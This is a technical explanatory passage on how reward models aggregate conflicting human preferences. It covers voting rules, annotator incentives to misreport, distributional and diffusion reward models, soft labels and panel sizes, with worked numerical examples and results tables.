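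The votes alone can't show whether B is a compromise. Suppose A advises charging the son rent, B advises against it, and C gives the same advice as B in clumsy prose. Sixty annotators want the son to pay and prefer good writing, so they rank the answers A, B, C. The other forty rank them B, C, A. These votes are identical to those in the earlier example, so B wins again, but here B isn't a middle position. Most annotators reject its advice, which comes first because the data also includes a badly written version of it.

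Near-copies are common in preference data because a language model often produces the same answer in several wordings. Halpern and colleagues describe work by Procaccia and colleagues, who proved that standard Bradley-Terry training is sensitive to near-copies and proposed giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. This remedy requires a measure of similarity, and its guarantee assumes that people's votes barely change between very similar responses. In the rent example, everyone prefers B to its clumsy copy, C, so giving B and C half as much weight as A would only cut B's lead from 0.31 to about 0.1.

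### Other rules for combining votes

A developer who knows what share of annotators prefers each response in every pair can apply other voting rules to the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that these shares are enough for the Copeland rule. The shares are not enough for plurality voting, which counts first choices. Among the rules that award points by rank, only Borda count can be calculated from the shares.

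Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judged training methods by two standards from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires a method to rank a above b if every annotator prefers a to b. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. Borda count meets the first standard but fails the second in the rent example, where the majority ranking is A, B, C and the scores put B first.

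A trained reward model may rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. The Borda theorem assumes that the model can set every score freely, but a real model computes its scores from shared parameters. Ge and colleagues analysed a simplified reward model that scores each response with a weighted sum of fixed features, and proved that Bradley-Terry training can cause this error. All the comparisons share the same weights, so the weights that best fit the rest of the data may reverse the order of a unanimous pair. Using only the majority preference for each pair doesn't fix the problem, because every method that does so can also misrank a unanimous pair in this setting.

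The proof relies on a constructed dataset and doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The problem may also be avoidable. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that a suitably reweighted Bradley-Terry loss can satisfy both standards.

Sometimes no set of scores can match the majority's preferences. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Bradley-Terry training gives all three responses the same score, so a developer would see a three-way tie and a predicted even split on every pair. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that scores can agree with the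 majority on every pair only when the majority preferences have no such cycle.

Nash learning from human feedback does not use scores. Developers train the chatbot against rival versions of itself, aiming for a mix of responses that would win at least half of the votes against any rival. In the three-way cycle, this chatbot gives each response a third of the time. In the rent example, it always gives A, because A beats both alternatives. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion, about s/2.

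The advantage can be much larger when developers keep the chatbot close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues describe a case in which the starting model almost never produces most people's favourite response, so the chatbot can realistically give only two others, a and b. Most people slightly prefer a, but a tiny minority loves b. Nearly all the comparisons were against the favourite, and b beat it slightly more often than a did because of that minority. The reward model therefore scores b above a, and the chatbot shifts to b. This requires annotators to have compared a very different mix of responses from the one the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly scores can do when the two mixes are the same.

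Nash learning would not help the low-income students. With only two responses, it picks the one that 80% of people prefer, as the Copeland rule would. It also doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers a response.

### The incentive to misreport

Borda count gives annotators a reason to lie about comparisons in which their favourite doesn't appear. In the original rent example, sixty annotators want a market rent, but the small contribution wins. If 21 of the sixty claim to prefer no rent to the small contribution, that option's score falls from 140 points to 119, and the market rent wins with 120.

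If all sixty bury B in this way, the forty can respond by claiming to prefer C to B as well. C then gets 140 points and wins. The reward model would give its top score to letting the son live rent-free, even though that was nobody's first choice and most people's last.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive makes reward models vulnerable to manipulation. To manipulate one, an annotator needs a rough idea of how others will vote and some interest in the chatbot's answers. A contractor who judges thousands of unrelated pairs may have neither, but an organised group that rates a chatbot's political answers could have both.

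Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that two recent methods designed for annotators with different preferences also reward misreporting. With one of these methods, a single dishonest annotator can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, an annotator claims a strong preference about a feature that no annotator cares about, and so gains influence over the features that matter.

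They also proved that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can end up achieving only 1/k of the best possible average value. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can ever gain by misreporting. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies here that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular annotator or always choose between the same two options.

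As a partial remedy, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each annotator's preferences separately and taking the median on each feature. An annotator who reports caring 100 times as much as they really do can shift an average a lot but barely moves a median. The method removes most, but not all, of the incentive to lie. Its guarantees need extra assumptions, including that each annotator's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. It also needs each annotator's identity, which the usual training record leaves out.

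## Can a reward model predict a spread of scores instead of one?

A reward model can predict a spread of scores for each response, and it can learn to do this from ordinary preference comparisons. When researchers trained one on a deliberate mix of conflicting labels, the spread widened as it should. Others tried the same method on labels from annotators who naturally disagreed, and it identified the pairs they disagreed on only slightly better than chance. Later versions do somewhat better.

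Most of this work starts from distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their Borda count theorem. A DPL model outputs a probability distribution over scores for each response instead of a single score. The distribution should represent how the response's value varies between people or labelling instructions. DPL needs no record of who made each comparison.

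### How distributional preference learning works

DPL has two versions. The mean-and-variance model outputs two numbers for each response, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of a bell curve (a normal distribution). To predict a choice between A and B, imagine drawing one score at random from each curve. The predicted share of annotators choosing A is the chance that A's draw is the higher one:

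P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, as in Bradley-Terry training.

Suppose response A has a mean score of 1, B has a mean score of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The square root of the summed variances is 0.71, and the difference in means divided by 0.71 is 1.41, so the model predicts that 92% of annotators will choose A. The loss is 0.08 for an annotator who chooses A and 2.54 for one who chooses B. If both standard deviations are 2 instead, the prediction drops to 64%, and the losses become 0.45 and 1.02.

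If 60 of 100 annotators choose A, the average loss is 1.07 with the narrow curves and 0.68 with the wide ones, close to the lowest possible value of 0.67. Training can therefore respond to a split vote by widening the curves. It could also keep them narrow and move their means to 0.25 apart, which gives the same 64%, so the votes on this pair alone don't determine which happens.

The categorical model replaces the bell curve with ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and assigns a probability to each. The predicted share choosing A is the probability that A's value is higher than B's, plus half the probability of a tie. Suppose there are only three values (0, 0.5 and 1), and the model gives A a 60% chance of being worth 1 and a 40% chance of being worth 0, while B is certain to be worth 0.5. The model then predicts that 60% of annotators will choose A, and the loss is 0.51 for an annotator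 who does and 0.92 for one who doesn't. Siththaranjan and colleagues also added a small bonus for spreading the probability across the values, because it made training more stable. The bonus widens the distributions a little whatever the annotators choose.

DPL aims to capture the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data. But real datasets are limited, and a prediction near 50% keeps the loss low both when people disagree about a response and when they agree but the model hasn't learned to judge that kind of response. A wide distribution can come from either situation.

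### Measuring how much the text explains

A DPL model also gives a summary of a whole dataset, called r² after a similar measure in regression:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within each distribution)

The means vary because some responses are better than others. The variance within each distribution reflects everything the text leaves out. If r² is 1, the text accounts for all the variation in value, and a lower r² indicates more hidden context.

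In the simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, only the responses from 0.8 upwards divided people. The means have a variance of 0.083, and the average variance within responses is 0.163, so the true r² is 0.34. The contested fifth of the responses produced about two thirds of the variation, so a low r² doesn't mean that most of a dataset is contested.

### A test with two labelling instructions

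Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested DPL on Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They found that the two parts contained such different prompts that a reward model could work out from the prompt which instruction applied. To hide the instruction, they had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the dataset under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the human annotators, it agreed with their labels 63% of the time, similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators.

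The researchers trained versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B on the helpful labels, on the harmless labels and on both together. With the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 for the helpful labels, 0.77 for the harmless ones and 0.53 for the mixture. With the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both kinds of model detected the conflict without any information about which instruction applied to which comparison.

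An r² value means little by itself. The mean-and-variance model scored 0.53 on the mixed labels, and the categorical model scored 0.53 on the harmless labels alone. To interpret it, a developer would need to train the same kind of model on both their own dataset and a second one known to be consistent.

The researchers also checked how often each model gave an unsafe response a higher score than a safe one. They used 187 pairs of chatbot responses to prompts written to get around safety training, each with one safe and one unsafe response. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the model gave the higher score to the response annotators had chosen as more helpful.

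| Model | Labels | Prefers the unsafe response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

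Predicting a spread did not reduce the preference for unsafe responses when the researchers compared responses by their average scores. The categorical model preferred the unsafe response in 60 of the 187 pairs, against 47 for the ordinary model. That number fell to 25 (13.4%) only when they compared responses by a low quantile, the score that the model predicts a response will exceed 99% of the time. An unsafe response that is helpful under one instruction and harmful under the other has a wide distribution, and so a low score at that quantile. The difference of 13 pairs between the two models could easily be chance, but the drop from 60 to 25 is too large for that.

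The hidden context in this test was a labelling instruction, not a question that divides the public. The test applied two opposed instructions to the same kinds of prompt, so the conflict was about as strong as a researcher could make it. Annotators in an ordinary dataset follow one set of instructions and disagree for many smaller reasons, such as how long an answer should be, so their disagreement is harder to learn from the text.

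### A test on real disagreement

Zhang and colleagues ran that harder test. They trained a mean-and-variance model with the original DPL loss on the individual votes in MultiPref and tested it as they had tested the ordinary reward models. Its accuracy, meaning how often an annotator had chosen the response with the higher mean, was 0.533. This is barely better than chance and well below the 0.648 of the Bradley-Terry model trained on the same votes. The loss may not be the cause of the low accuracy, since it matched ordinary training on Anthropic's data.

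Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well each model detects disagreement, as they had for the ordinary models' margins. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The curve plots the share of diverging pairs correctly flagged as divisive against the share of other pairs wrongly flagged, at every possible cutoff for flagging a pair. They rated a pair as more divisive when the two means were closer together and the standard deviations were larger, and used a separate set of 500 examples to choose how much weight to give each factor. The model trained with the original DPL loss scored 0.549.

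They then made two changes to the method. One concerns the assumption that the two draws are independent, which ignores that someone who likes one response tends to like similar ones. In the simulation described above, half the people value the responses 0.95 and 0.85 highly and prefer 0.95. The other half see no value in either, which counts as a tie, so 0.95 should get 75% of the votes. Two independent draws from the correct distributions would give it 62.5%, because they include cases where a person loves one response and sees no value in the other, and the simulation has no such people.

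Zhang and colleagues therefore let the two scores correlate. With a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their difference becomes √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)). If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 2, a correlation of 0.5 raises the predicted share choosing A from 64% to 69%. They set ρ for each pair to the share of annotators who called it a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. The tie share is a rough substitute for the real correlation. If an answer divides people and a clumsy copy of it is plainly worse, nobody will call the pair a tie, so ρ is 0 even though opinions of the two answers rise and fall together.

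The other change is in what the model learns from each vote. Both versions trained on every annotator's preferences, but the original loss ignores ties and treats a slight preference the same as a significant one. Zhang and colleagues divided the difference between the two drawn scores into bands. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. The table shows what two models would predict if both gave a 69% chance that A's score is higher.

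| Annotator's label | Means 1 apart, spread of difference 2 | Means 0.25 apart, spread of difference 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 40% | 1% |
| A slightly better | 20% | 30% |
| Tie | 17% | 62% |
| B slightly better | 12% | 7% |
| B significantly better | 11% | 0% |

The original loss doesn't distinguish between these two models, though they describe very different groups of annotators. Many in the left-hand column have strong, opposing preferences, while most in the right-hand column see no difference. Zhang and colleagues trained their model to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted percentages and the annotators' labels. If two of four annotators find A significantly better, one finds B slightly better and one finds B significantly better, this loss is 0.51 for the left-hand model and 4.27 for the right-hand one.

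| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, original loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, both changes | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |

The changed model predicts a spread of scores and still predicts individual votes as well as an ordinary reward model does. Its AUROC for identifying diverging pairs is a modest 0.615 on MultiPref. If the divisiveness scores of diverging pairs and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that catches half of the diverging pairs would also flag about a third of the others. Out of 100 MultiPref pairs, of which about 39 diverge, it would flag roughly 20 diverging pairs and 21 others. On HelpSteer2, the two changes raised AUROC by only 0.009, well within the margin of error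 for 500 test pairs.

Part of the improvement over ordinary reward models comes from how badly those models do. If Zhang and colleagues had counted large margins instead of small ones as a sign of disagreement, NVIDIA's model would have scored 0.60 on MultiPref instead of 0.40, almost as high as their own model. A developer couldn't have known in advance to reverse the margins, and there is no reason to expect this to work on another dataset. But it suggests that the text of these responses carries weak signals of disagreement, such as length, that a model can pick up without representing anyone's opinions.

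### Why a bell curve can't show two camps

A bell curve has a single peak, at its mean. Suppose half the annotators value a response at 1 and the other half at −1. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and a bell curve with those values puts 38% of the annotators between −0.5 and 0.5, although none of them gave a score in that range. A group with varied but mostly mild opinions could have the same mean and standard deviation, so the model would predict the same curve for both groups.

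The error can also make the model predict the wrong majority. In the college-admissions example, the value of the Pell Grant information has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4, while leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation predicts that 61% of students will prefer to see the information, but only 20% do. To match that 20%, a mean-and-variance model trained on the votes would have to move the mean below zero. It would then rank including the information below leaving it out, as an ordinary reward model does.

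A reward model can represent divided opinion if it predicts a distribution with room for several peaks. The categorical version of distributional preference learning can put probability at both ends of its scale. Zhang and colleagues built a similar model from the 1-to-5 ratings in HelpSteer2, a classifier that predicts the share of annotators who will give each rating. They measured divisiveness by multiplying the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5. A response that gets both ratings from 40% of annotators scores 0.16, while one with equal numbers of 2s and 4s scores 0, so the measure detects only extreme splits. It reached an AUROC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2, the best result in the study, though the classifier's accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.659. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on several ratings of each response, which show the spread of opinion directly,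 while preference comparisons don't.

Quantile models also work from ratings. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained a model to predict 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and honesty. For the 90% quantile, a guess that is one point too low adds 0.9 to the training loss and a guess that is one point too high adds 0.1, so the loss is lowest at the value that 90% of ratings fall below. If 40% of annotators rate a response 1 and the rest rate it 5, the quantiles up to 35% should be 1 and those from 45% upwards should be 5, and this jump shows that the annotators are split into two groups.

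Dorka's model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, while a similar model that predicts a single score per attribute scored 90.8. RewardBench doesn't test whether the model's predicted spread of scores matches human disagreement. Dorka left it to future work to train on raw, conflicting labels for the same responses, so the model had to learn the spread from differences between the scores of similar responses.

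Dorka's model can hide a conflict between attributes in its last step, which calculates each quantile of the overall score as a weighted sum of the same quantile of every attribute. If everyone gives a response the highest score for helpfulness (1) and the lowest for harmlessness (0), and the two attributes have a weight of 0.5 each, every quantile of the overall score is 0.5. A response that everyone scores 0.5 on both attributes gets the same result.

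A predicted spread of scores may not be meant to represent disagreement among annotators. *Z-Reward* (2026) describes a reward model for generated images that predicts a probability for each score on a rubric. The paper presents the spread as the model's uncertainty between neighbouring scores, and explicitly not as a record of how annotators voted on each image.

### Diffusion reward models

The newest approach doesn't fix the shape of the distribution in advance. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diffusion Reward Models* that each earlier design limits what the model can represent. Bell curves have only one peak, categorical models are only as fine as their bins, and separately predicted quantiles can come out in the wrong order, with the 60% quantile below the 50% one. They instead use diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, which starts from random noise and removes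 it in steps to produce a sample.

The model has two parts. An existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, with its scoring layer removed, reads the prompt and response and turns them into a list of numbers. A much smaller network, the diffusion head, then generates scores. During training, the researchers take a known rating r, mix it with a random number ε, and train the head to work out what ε was:

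noisy rating = √α × r + √(1 − α) × ε

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the rating remains in the noisy rating. If r is 0.8, α is 0.64 and ε is −0.5, the noisy rating is 0.64 − 0.30 = 0.34. The head receives 0.34, the noise level and the representation of the text, and should output ε, which is −0.5. Knowing ε lets us recover the rating, since (0.34 + 0.30) / 0.8 = 0.8.

To score a new response, the head starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Wang and colleagues repeat this 32 times, and the results form the distribution. If similar responses in the training data received either very low or very high ratings, a noisy value above the middle tends to move towards the high ratings and one below it towards the low ratings. The results then collect in two groups.

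The width of the spread and its number of peaks depend partly on a setting called classifier-free guidance. At each step the head makes one prediction with the text and one without it, and the standard configuration multiplies the difference between them by seven. This common technique makes the scores depend more strongly on the text, but they no longer follow the distribution that the head learned, which makes the spread harder to interpret.

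The researchers trained one version on about 569,000 examples with ratings for up to 19 attributes, and another on 273,000 preference comparisons. Comparisons have no ratings, so the researchers gave the chosen and rejected responses artificial scores one point apart and added a Bradley-Terry loss. They tested only the ratings-trained version against human disagreement. For each response in HelpSteer2, they measured the distance between the model's distribution and several annotators' ratings on a 0-to-4 scale. The table compares the model with a baseline that ignores the text and predicts the dataset's overall mix of ratings for every response. A lower distance is better.

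| Distance from the annotators' ratings | Helpfulness, diffusion | Helpfulness, overall mix | Correctness, diffusion | Correctness, overall mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| L1 | 0.907 | 1.012 | 1.006 | 0.994 |

The Wasserstein distance is the average number of points that ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so predicting a 3 instead of a 4 is a small error. The Jensen-Shannon and L1 distances compare the share of ratings at each point of the scale, so predicting a 3 instead of a 4 is as large an error as predicting a 1. The diffusion model did better than the baseline on all three measures for helpfulness, but worse on two of the three for correctness.

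These distances can't reach zero, because each response had only a few raters. Suppose a population is evenly split between 0 and 4, and three people rate the response. Their ratings will split two to one or be unanimous. A model that predicted the population's even split exactly would still have an average Wasserstein distance of 1.0 from the three ratings, more than the diffusion model's 0.804 across all responses.

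Wang and colleagues also counted how often the model's scores formed separate groups. For helpfulness, this happened for 37.6% of responses whose human ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% of those with ratings at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness were almost the same. So the model has learned something about which responses divide people, but it distinguishes them poorly from the rest. In HelpSteer2, about 43% of responses had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart. If the tested responses had the same mix, raters almost agreed on nearly half of the responses for which the model predicted separate groups. Some of these may still be contested, since three to five raters can agree by chance.

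The paper doesn't show that diffusion detects disagreement better than its rivals, because Wang and colleagues did not run the HelpSteer2 test on a categorical or quantile model, or on one that predicts a separate bell curve for each response. The only baselines were the overall mix, one bell curve for all responses, and a single predicted score. On five ordinary benchmarks, the diffusion model averaged 66.2, compared with 66.1 for a reward model that predicts bell curves and 76.9 for the strongest single-score model of similar size, which was trained on far more data.

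A developer who only wants to find contested items may not need the full distribution. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) compared models that predict every rating's share with models that predict only the variance, using three datasets of human ratings on subjects such as offensive language and hate speech. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of contested items a model finds with the share of its flags that are right, were very similar, mostly a little above 0.6. Predicting only the variance worked slightly better for offensive language, and predicting the full distribution worked better for hate speech. Unlike the variance, the full distribution can also show whether people who disagree form two camps and how large each one is.

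## What do soft labels keep, and how many annotators do they need?

A soft label keeps the share of annotators who preferred each response, so training a reward model on it doesn't push the model to treat a 60–40 vote as a clear win. But most datasets with several votes per pair have only three to five, and a panel that small often fails to show that opinion is divided. On an evenly divided question, it takes about 25 annotators to bring the typical error in the estimated share down to 10 percentage points. Much smaller panels can still show how much people disagree across a whole dataset.

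### Training on a vote share

Suppose a share p of the annotators preferred A to B, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts a share q. The soft-label loss is

loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This loss is lowest when q equals p, where the reward margin is log(p / (1 − p)). For a 60% vote, that margin is 0.41, as found earlier. With a majority label, no finite margin minimizes the loss.

Training on every vote separately leads to the same margin. If three of five annotators chose A, the model incurs −log q three times and −log(1 − q) twice. The average is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is the soft-label loss. The two methods differ only in how they weight pairs. Training on separate votes gives a pair with five votes five times the weight of a pair with one, while soft labels weight them equally unless the developer adjusts for it. Every pair in MultiPref has four votes, so the methods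 are equivalent there apart from how they treat ties. Soft labels alone are therefore unlikely to fix the problem Zhang and colleagues found, where a model trained on every vote was as decisive on divided pairs as on agreed ones.

Both methods assume that each annotator's label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states this assumption explicitly and notes that mainstream reward models depend on it, often without their developers realising it. The assumption fails when annotators come from a narrow group, and collecting more votes from that group doesn't fix this.

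Developers also have to decide how to count ties. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each response and gives slight and clear preferences the same weight. If two MultiPref annotators choose A, one chooses B and one declares a tie, the soft label for A is 62.5%. Four ties and a two–two split both produce a 50% label, so that label can mean either that annotators were indifferent or that they disagreed.

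### What a small panel misses

On a question that divides people evenly, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree 25% of the time, and five will all agree 6% of the time. When they all agree, the soft label is 100% or 0%, and it pushes the margin up without limit, just as a majority label would.

On a question that divides people 70–30, most members of a three-person panel will favour the minority view 22% of the time. The table shows how these errors shrink as the panel grows. The typical error is the standard deviation of the panel's vote share around the true share.

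| Annotators | 50–50 question: all agree | 50–50 question: typical error | 70–30 question: all agree | 70–30 question: majority picks the minority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 29 points | 37% | 22% |
| 5 | 6% | 22 points | 17% | 16% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 17 points | 4% | 10% |
| 15 | under 0.1% | 13 points | 0.5% | 5% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 10 points | under 0.1% | 2% |

The typical error falls with the square root of the panel size, so halving it takes four times as many annotators.

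Adding an imaginary vote to each side keeps the log-odds of a unanimous panel finite. Kang and Mussmann (2026) do this in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* when they turn votes on toxic comments into log-odds, which are on the same scale as reward margins. A 3–0 vote becomes 4–1, a margin of 1.39, and a 5–0 vote becomes 6–1, a margin of 1.79. But a question with a 3–0 vote gets a margin of 1.39 even if everyone in the population would agree on it. They trained classifiers to predict such margins directly and found inconsistent benefits over ordinary training.

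Small panels also make people look more united than they are. Three annotators judging an evenly divided question will split two to one 75% of the time and agree the rest of the time, so the majority's share averages 75%. A dataset of only 50–50 questions would therefore appear to have an average split of 75–25.

One common measure of disagreement is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when opinion is evenly divided and 0 when everyone agrees. With n annotators, the measured value is on average (n − 1)/n times the true one, so when opinion is evenly divided, three annotators give an average of 0.167 instead of 0.25. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) removes this bias from a dataset's average, but it can't correct the value for a single pair, since a 3–0 vote on a contested question still gives 0.

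With more than two possible answers, the correction is less clear. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, used GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments each labelled with emotions by about three annotators, to estimate how much of a classifier's error is unavoidable because people disagree. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, the lowest achievable error was 26% under the simplest estimator and 39% under one designed for small samples. Depending on the estimator, the unavoidable part made up 38% to 103% of the classifier's actual error. A figure above 100% is impossible because it would mean the classifier had beaten the limit. Inoshita considers it safe to claim only that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable.

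Careless annotators bias the estimate in the opposite direction, because their mistakes add disagreement that doesn't reflect people's views. Inoshita's lower limit therefore accounts for annotator error as well as panel size.

### More votes per pair or more pairs

With a fixed budget, a developer can collect many votes on a few pairs or a few votes on many pairs. Suppose annotators prefer a certain kind of response 60% of the time on average, and the true share varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 1,000 votes, the typical error in estimating the average share is 1.5 points if each vote is on a different pair, 2.0 points with five votes on each of 200 pairs, and 2.4 points with ten votes on each of 100 pairs. A vote on a new pair adds more information about the average than another vote on the same pair, which supports the usual practice of collecting one vote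 per pair when the developer wants only the average.

With one vote per pair, a dataset in which every pair divides people 60–40 looks the same as one in which everyone prefers the first response on 60% of pairs and the second on the rest. With a second vote on each pair, the two annotators would agree on 52% of pairs in the first dataset and on all of them in the second. Two votes per pair are therefore enough to estimate average disagreement in a large dataset, but far too few to identify which pairs are contested.

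Identifying individual contested pairs is expensive. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human label, 25 votes on each of 10,000 pairs would cost at least $250,000, and the same money would buy one vote on each of 250,000 pairs.

A cheaper approach is to collect more votes only where the first annotators disagree. GoEmotions used this approach, as Inoshita and Ueno (2026) describe in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*. In its validation data, 28.5% of comments received extra annotators after the first three disagreed. But the first three annotators agree by chance on a quarter of evenly divided questions, and this method collects no more votes on those.

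### Soft labels in language processing

Researchers in natural-language processing studied soft labels well before reward models became common. Kang and Mussmann trace the older approach, which treats disagreement as a nuisance, to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene that estimates the true label and each annotator's reliability together. Later work found patterns in the disagreement. In 2019, Peterson and colleagues trained image classifiers on the full distribution of people's labels and found that this improved the classifiers' performance on unfamiliar images. In 2020, Nie and colleagues collected 100 annotations per example for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Existing models were almost perfect on the examples where people agreed and no better than chance where they didn't.

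The same approach has been useful for moral questions. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 625,000 ethical judgments on 32,000 real-life anecdotes, about 20 each, and published the distribution of judgments for each one. With 20 votes, the measured split on an evenly divided question is typically off by about 11 percentage points. Because people disagree, even a perfect model can't predict every judgment. If 60% of people blame the storyteller, a model that predicts blame will still be wrong about 40% of individual judgments. Lourie and colleagues therefore developed a way to estimate the best score any model could achieve. They also tested ways of training a model to separate uncertainty due to disagreement from uncertainty due to gaps in what the model has learned. Their models did considerably better on simplified moral situations than on the full anecdotes.

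Evidence is mixed on whether soft labels improve training. Kang and Mussmann report that Kurniawan and colleagues (2025) compared many methods and found that soft labels and separate votes both outperformed more complex approaches. But when Inoshita and Ueno trained three standard classifiers on GoEmotions, soft labels didn't bring predictions closer to the annotators' distributions than majority labels did. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is closer) was 0.528 to 0.538 with soft labels and 0.516 to 0.524 with majority labels. Their own, more elaborate method scored 0.490 with soft labels and 0.492 with majority labels, so almost none of its advantage came from soft labels. They trained only a small final layer on a fixed language model, and three to five votes spread over 28 categories make a noisy target, so a reward model with two options might benefit more from soft labels.

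### Predicting vote shares in LeWiDi-2025

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and results of a competition to predict how people disagree. Fifteen teams submitted predictions on up to four datasets. In one task, teams predicted the distribution of labels for each item, and in another they predicted each annotator's label.

In earlier competitions, the organisers had scored soft labels by cross-entropy, the loss described above. They replaced it because research had shown that it gives counterintuitive results. For irony and inference between sentences, they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If every annotator found a post ironic and a system predicted 80%, the distance is 0.4, because each of the two shares is off by 0.2. For sarcasm and paraphrase, which annotators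 rated on a numerical scale, they used the Wasserstein distance.

The baseline in the table predicts the same distribution for every item, the one most common in the training data. Lower numbers are better, but they can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | Items | Baseline | Opt-ICL (overall winner) | Lowest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 7,036 | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| Irony | 18,778 | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.422 |
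| Paraphrase | 500 | 3.231 | 1.200 | 0.983 |
| Inference | 500 | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.233 |

The winning system, Opt-ICL, is a language model that its developers trained on more than 40 datasets with many disagreements between annotators, and then on each of the competition's datasets. The twinhter system, based on a much smaller language model, had the lowest distances on the two small datasets, although its lead over Opt-ICL on the paraphrase dataset was not statistically significant.

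The three highest-ranked teams predicted each annotator's answer and then added up the answers to get a soft label. This suggests that knowing who voted helps to predict the soft label. But the PromotionGo team, whose system used no information about annotators, tied for first place on irony. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the leading systems would predict new annotators' answers.

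Irony was the hardest dataset to improve on. The winner's distance of 0.422 means its predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by 21 points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Part of the remaining error comes from the small panels, which averaged five annotators per post. If people were evenly divided on a post, a system that correctly predicted 50% would still miss the five annotators' recorded share by 19 points on average.

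### Several reward functions instead of one

A soft label gives the reward model a better target, but a single score per response still can't match every set of votes. In the earlier example of one short answer and two long ones, two equally weighted reward functions can match the votes exactly. One ranks the short answer first, the other ranks it last, and both rank the corrected long answer above the uncorrected one.

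Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) generalise this idea in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. A set of reward functions is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the share of functions that prefer A equals the share of annotators who do. The functions can have unequal weights. The error is the squared difference between the two shares, averaged over pairs. If 60% of annotators and 50% of the functions prefer A, the error for that pair is 0.01.

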